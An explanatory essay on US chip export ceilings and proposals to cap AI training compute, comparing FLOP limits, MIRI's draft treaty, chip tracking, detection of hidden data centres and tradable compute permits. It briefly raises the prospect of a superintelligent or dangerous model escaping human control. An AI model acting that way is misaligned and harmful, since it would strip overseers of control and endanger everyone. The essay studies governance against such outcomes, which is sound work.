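The three limits determine who receives chips but do not reduce the number that factories make. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that BIS keeps from a Chinese company goes to another buyer, often an American one. The January 2026 rule makes this purpose explicit by putting American orders first. Export limits could reduce production if manufacturers ran short of other customers, but Nvidia has not. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions supported a cap on production, so total output fell. The chip export ceilings would do little to help a government that wanted to slow AI development everywhere.

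The case for the ceilings is that they give the United States and its allies more time. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. ChinaTalk has modelled what the November rule could add, counting only clusters big enough to train leading models. By the end of 2028, each tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops would delay the growth of that capacity by slightly more than a month. Stopping half of it would therefore cause a delay of about half a year.

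That is a delay in computing power. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, because a company that is behind can copy published methods or train on a rival's answers, and may find ways to use its chips more efficiently. The result also depends on how much rented computing the rule stops, which accounts for about half of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model. A delay of a few months may still matter to officials who think AI will soon affect military power, but it matters less to anyone who expects a longer competition.

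Nvidia mainly objects that the limits create customers for its Chinese rivals. Huang said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker, reported that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times what it had been a year earlier. Chinese programmers who learn to use domestic chips may not return to Nvidia, and revenue from those chips pays for better designs. Supporters of H200 sales argue that China would remain more dependent on American technology if it could buy American chips that are good but not the best.

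Beijing's handling of the H200 weakens that argument. When the United States offered the chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own manufacturers. It had also been subsidising chipmaking for years before the 2022 controls, so it would probably have reserved part of the market for domestic companies under any American policy. The controls made that easier by removing the competitor that Chinese buyers preferred.

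Chinese chipmakers cannot quickly expand production to meet higher demand, because American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many advanced chips they can make. The United States also restricts the fast memory that these chips need. ChinaTalk notes that rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, which makes them more useful for training. The export ceilings will therefore keep China short of computing power only while the limits on machines and memory hold. If Chinese factories overcome those limits, the ceilings on finished chips will mainly reduce American companies' sales.

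## 2023 to 2026: proposals to cap computing power for AI

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed limits on how much computing companies can use for AI. Export ceilings affect which countries receive AI chips, but they don't limit how much computing a company does with them. Many of those proposing limits fear that someone will build artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it.

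Some early proposals were mild. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists several from 2023, including a national registry of large models and identity checks on cloud companies' customers. Later proposals would ban the largest training runs worldwide.

### What a cap could limit

The most common proposal caps the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, the computation that builds a model. A developer can estimate this total in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. The cap applies to each run separately and does not limit a company's total computation, so a company could train any number of models just below it.

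A limit on speed, in FLOP per second, restricts how powerful a computer may be or how fast a finished model may run. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10²⁰ FLOP per second is the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cap on training alone would not limit the computing used to run models. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer prompts, about as much as it takes to train the largest models.

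Governments could also limit how many chips anyone holds or how many factories make. Like the caps on CFCs, a production cap would apply to only a few companies, but it would work slowly. Chips wear out or become obsolete, so in the long run their number settles at yearly production multiplied by their working life. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If each lasted five years, a cap of about 4 million a year would keep the number steady, and a lower cap would gradually reduce it. The cap would have to be measured in computing power, since manufacturers could otherwise make fewer but more powerful chips.

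### Four ceilings on a training run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest of the four main limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a limit ten times higher for what they call a "Compute Pause Button".

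*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, allows a thousand times as much computing as MIRI's proposal. So does "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

The table uses figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected. The last column gives how many H100s it would take to reach the banned size in 100 days, using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed.

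| Proposal | Banned training run, in FLOP | Banned speed, in FLOP per second | Reporting, licensing or monitoring starts at | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | none | 10²² FLOP | 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none given | 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 120,000 |

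A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so one of 10²⁷ would cost about a billion at the same prices. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times Scher and colleagues' limit. Aguirre chose a limit above any model that existed when he wrote in 2025. By January 2026, according to Bornstein and Bedi, the largest training runs were rapidly approaching Aguirre's limit.

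MIRI explained its choice in a later post. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a superintelligence, and the team compared this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expected a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, by which time developers could do more with 10²⁴ FLOP.

Aguirre expects less of his cap, which is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that it probably would not stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society, so for that he relies on licensing and on making companies and their executives liable for harm. His limit is somewhat stricter than it looks because it covers all the computing behind a model's output. According to the appendix of Keep the Future Human, this includes preparing the data and running any earlier models that produced some of that data.

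Miotti and colleagues' limit on speed could matter more than their limit on size. If the speed limit applies to a computer used for training, that computer would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

### How the most detailed plan would work

Scher and colleagues wrote their plan as a draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its governing council. A technical body would coordinate inspections. The restrictions would stay in place until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. One possible condition for lifting them would be that researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in making AI do what people want.

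Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

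By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded this limit, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but ban any further training run on them above 10²³ FLOP.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits, so governments would have to gather every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A group that size could do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

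Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Smaller owners might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Each government would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

Inspectors would then check how the chips were being used, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of some of the declared work. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a site to running existing models. If the inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

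Aguirre would rely more on the chips themselves. A chip could require a licence that expires after a certain amount of computing, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Timing its reply to a signal could also show roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. He thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too easy to tamper with, and cite an estimate that reliable ones would take two to five years to make.

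Under the draft treaty, inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. They could start with the only three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need, and with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the processors. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The treaty would let the council impose a yearly cap on chip production, though it would set none itself. The cap would allow enough new chips to replace old ones and expand approved uses a little. It is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and building a superintelligence before others could react. Scher and colleagues also considered a moratorium on making AI chips, but they would turn to it only if tracking failed, because it would lose the benefits of using new chips for permitted work.

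### Countries that stay out

Coalition members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with outsiders. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but each sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, because a country could keep using the machines for years after leaving the coalition. Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, although the coalition could end that too. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

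This is harsher than anything in the whaling or fishing agreements. A few whalers outside a treaty reduced its benefits, whereas Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

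The plan's inspection rules could weaken it. The United States and China would both have to agree to inspect a suspected secret site, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. Military data centres might also get lighter inspections, even though a government that wanted to cheat would probably use one.

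### A cap that has to shrink

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at C and is meant to hold capability constant must after t years be

C / gᵗ

If efficiency triples each year, the cap must be 27 times lower after three years, or 216 times lower if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

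| Cap at the start, in FLOP | After three years at 3 times a year | After three years at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, Scher and colleagues' ban would have to cover training runs less than half the size of the largest they would now leave unmonitored. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without inspection, would reach the lowered limit in under four days, or in 27 days at the slower rate. The strictest and loosest caps are also only a few years of progress apart. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ after about six years at the slower rate or four at the faster one.

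The slower rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency improving by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so the right cut after three years could be anywhere from a factor of 6 to about 150. MIRI wrote that newer data seemed to show a much faster trend, but gave no figure. The sixfold rate is an illustration of such a trend, not a measurement.

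Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal improvement. Another such jump could make a cap far too high before officials noticed. Some recent models do better by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a cap on training does not count that computing.

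Fishing crews also become more effective, but only by perhaps a few per cent a year, so fisheries managers have much longer to respond.

Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips to slow improvement in both. If the ban worked, the cap could stay where it was. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But a new idea in mathematics or programming may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so a research ban would probably be harder to enforce than the limit on chips.

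The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep it lower. Countries often blocked lower catch limits in the whaling commission, and under this treaty either the United States or China could block a lower cap on its own.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

As the cap falls, fewer chips are needed to break it, so inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, studied this problem in July 2026. Koopmanschap had also worked on Al Ramiah's proposal.

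They divide enforcement into watching chips at declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain possible as the cap falls, because inspectors know which chips they are watching and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder, and their comparison of the proposals lists no measures for it in Al Ramiah's proposal or Aguirre's.

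Sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. Their computers draw about 10 megawatts, and their large cooling equipment stands out. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of them. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

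The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from a single public analysis by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

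They know even less about sites that a government or company deliberately hides. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Sales records give a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and further work would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. Many of those may belong to companies nobody has identified.

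By these figures, the highest caps would be the easiest to enforce at first. Ten thousand H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day and 10²⁵ in about 12 days, but 10²⁷ would take them just over three years. This advantage would shrink quickly. After three years of efficiency improving threefold a year, the same chips would need only about six weeks to train a model equivalent to one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

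Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a site that draws 10 megawatts will contain more computing power every year. That is one reason the draft treaty bans research on more efficient chips.

MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably find groups of just over 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside secret projects will report them, and would offer these informants asylum and protection from retaliation. Informants could help a lot, because a large project needs many staff. But whole crews of Soviet whalers knew about the false catch reports, and the full story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

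### Permits that companies could trade

Two other proposals would let companies buy and sell the right to compute, as fishing companies trade quotas. Neither tries to stop superintelligence.

Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies and universities compete. Their allowances cover only the running of models for customers, because they consider a cap on all AI computing unrealistic and harmful to research. A company would receive free allowances each year according to

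allowances = computing done × benchmark × adjustment

The benchmark is the energy that an efficient company needs for each operation, and the adjustment lets a regulator reward clean power or penalise violations. For example, if the benchmark is 1 and there is no adjustment, a company that did 100 units of computing gets 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of energy for each unit of computing, it can do the same work with 80 allowances and sell the other 20. A company that needs 1.25 units would have to buy 25 more allowances or do less computing.

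Bornstein and Bedi also use a mathematical model to argue that companies would compute less. In it, a company chooses an amount of computing, x, to maximise

−x⁻ᵏ − ax

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks with more computing, and k sets how fast it shrinks. The second is the cost of computing, at a price of a per unit. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With trading, every unit also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price of b, and the best choice becomes

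x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both prices are 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1.

That result depends entirely on the assumed price, not on the number of allowances. If every company were like this one and received enough allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell 2.9 units' worth and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to computing 10 units. The scheme reduces computing only if allowances are scarce, but under the formula companies receive more allowances as they compute more, so total use could keep growing. As described, the system limits energy per operation more than it caps computing.

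In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the total computing power used for "high-stakes" training runs, but gives no number. A regulator would decide which runs were high-stakes, set the cap for each period and auction permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run of 10 units would need 8 permits with a multiplier of 0.8, and 15 with a multiplier of 1.5, so companies would save money by making their models safer. Some of the auction revenue could pay for inspectors and testing in poorer countries.

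The multiplier resembles the Montreal Protocol's ozone weights, but those rest on chemists' measurements of how much ozone each gas destroys. Setting the multiplier would require evaluators to judge how dangerous a model might become, although Christoph recommends regulating computing because it avoids subjective judgements. If most developers earned low multipliers, the same number of permits would also allow much more computing.

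He recognises that regulators may get the numbers wrong at first. The European Union issued too many carbon permits in the early years of its market, and prices crashed until it tightened the cap. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%.

Scher and colleagues worry about the danger from a single very large training run. A cap on total computing power does little to reduce that danger, as does a tax on training data. Under Christoph's scheme, one rich company could buy enough permits for such a run while everyone else cut back, and the total would stay within the cap.

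### Does computing power measure danger?

One criticism is that computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy" and argue that governments should not use it directly for high-stakes decisions. A small model trained on biology might be more dangerous than a large model trained on other data.

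Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that more computing power does tend to produce more capable models, and that officials can measure it before training starts and check it from outside. They add that computing power would become a less useful measure if that relationship broke down. Koessler worked on both papers, and the two positions are compatible, because the claim that officials can use computing power to choose which models to examine more closely is weaker than the claim that they can use it to choose which to ban.

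MIRI would also rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and MIRI thinks that finding out afterwards could be too late. This is a good argument for limiting computing power instead if the first dangerous model might escape control. If developers could test a dangerous model and then safely contain it, tests would be the better basis for a limit.

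### Who gains, who loses and who is watched

A cap below the size of existing models would also protect the companies that own them, as quotas based on past catches protected established fishing fleets. The companies could keep selling those models, while newcomers could not legally train rivals as large. The draft treaty would reduce this advantage by limiting further training, which would stop the old models from improving much. Newcomers could also use existing models that are free to download, but these usually don't include the most capable ones, so the owners would keep much of their advantage.

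Bornstein and Bedi would give the largest companies the most allowances, because equal shares would force a company like OpenAI to turn customers away. They expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling their surplus allowances. But large companies can more easily afford the newest chips, which use less energy per operation, so they may often be the ones with a surplus to sell.

Critics also worry about surveillance. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse powers to centralise chips and track researchers. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. Only readers who think someone is likely to build one soon will find that comparison persuasive. Aguirre's plan would initially need less monitoring, because it affects only a few large companies and inspectors need not see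 their data or models. As efficiency improves, however, home computers will eventually be able to reach any fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

The draft treaty's largest drawback might be the benefits people would miss. Existing AI services could continue, and developers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease. But if a more capable general model would have sped up medical research, people would wait decades for that help. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would weigh the same benefits very differently. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad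 outcome if AI surpassed people at every task.

Even people who accept the higher estimate might prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting would make a cap harder to enforce, because more chips would have spread around the world. They add that once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would also have to control how people ran it, which is more intrusive than checking whether they are training a new one. Their first point is strong, because hidden chips are already the hardest part of enforcement. But the case for acting now is weaker for anyone who doubts that today's methods can lead to superintelligence.

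### What governments and companies have accepted

Apparently, no major government or leading AI company had endorsed any of these caps by late 2026. Governments have instead passed laws that give developers extra duties above certain thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and assess their risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training at that same threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report large training runs, but the government has since rescinded it.

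Such thresholds may also rise over time, whereas a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall every year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends starting at 10²⁶ FLOP and raising the figure so that the rules continue to affect only the few largest developers. Governments that already count FLOP would have some of the measurements a cap needs, but rules with a rising threshold would leave out more and more of the models that a cap was meant to stop.

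Scher and colleagues quote the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warning of catastrophe, though none of the three calls for a limit on computing in the quoted passages. Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he joined the race partly because it would go ahead without him. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Scher and colleagues wrote, however, that the governments of the United States and China were not yet worried enough to agree to a halt, and therefore suggested introducing their treaty in stages, starting with measures to build trust and share information.
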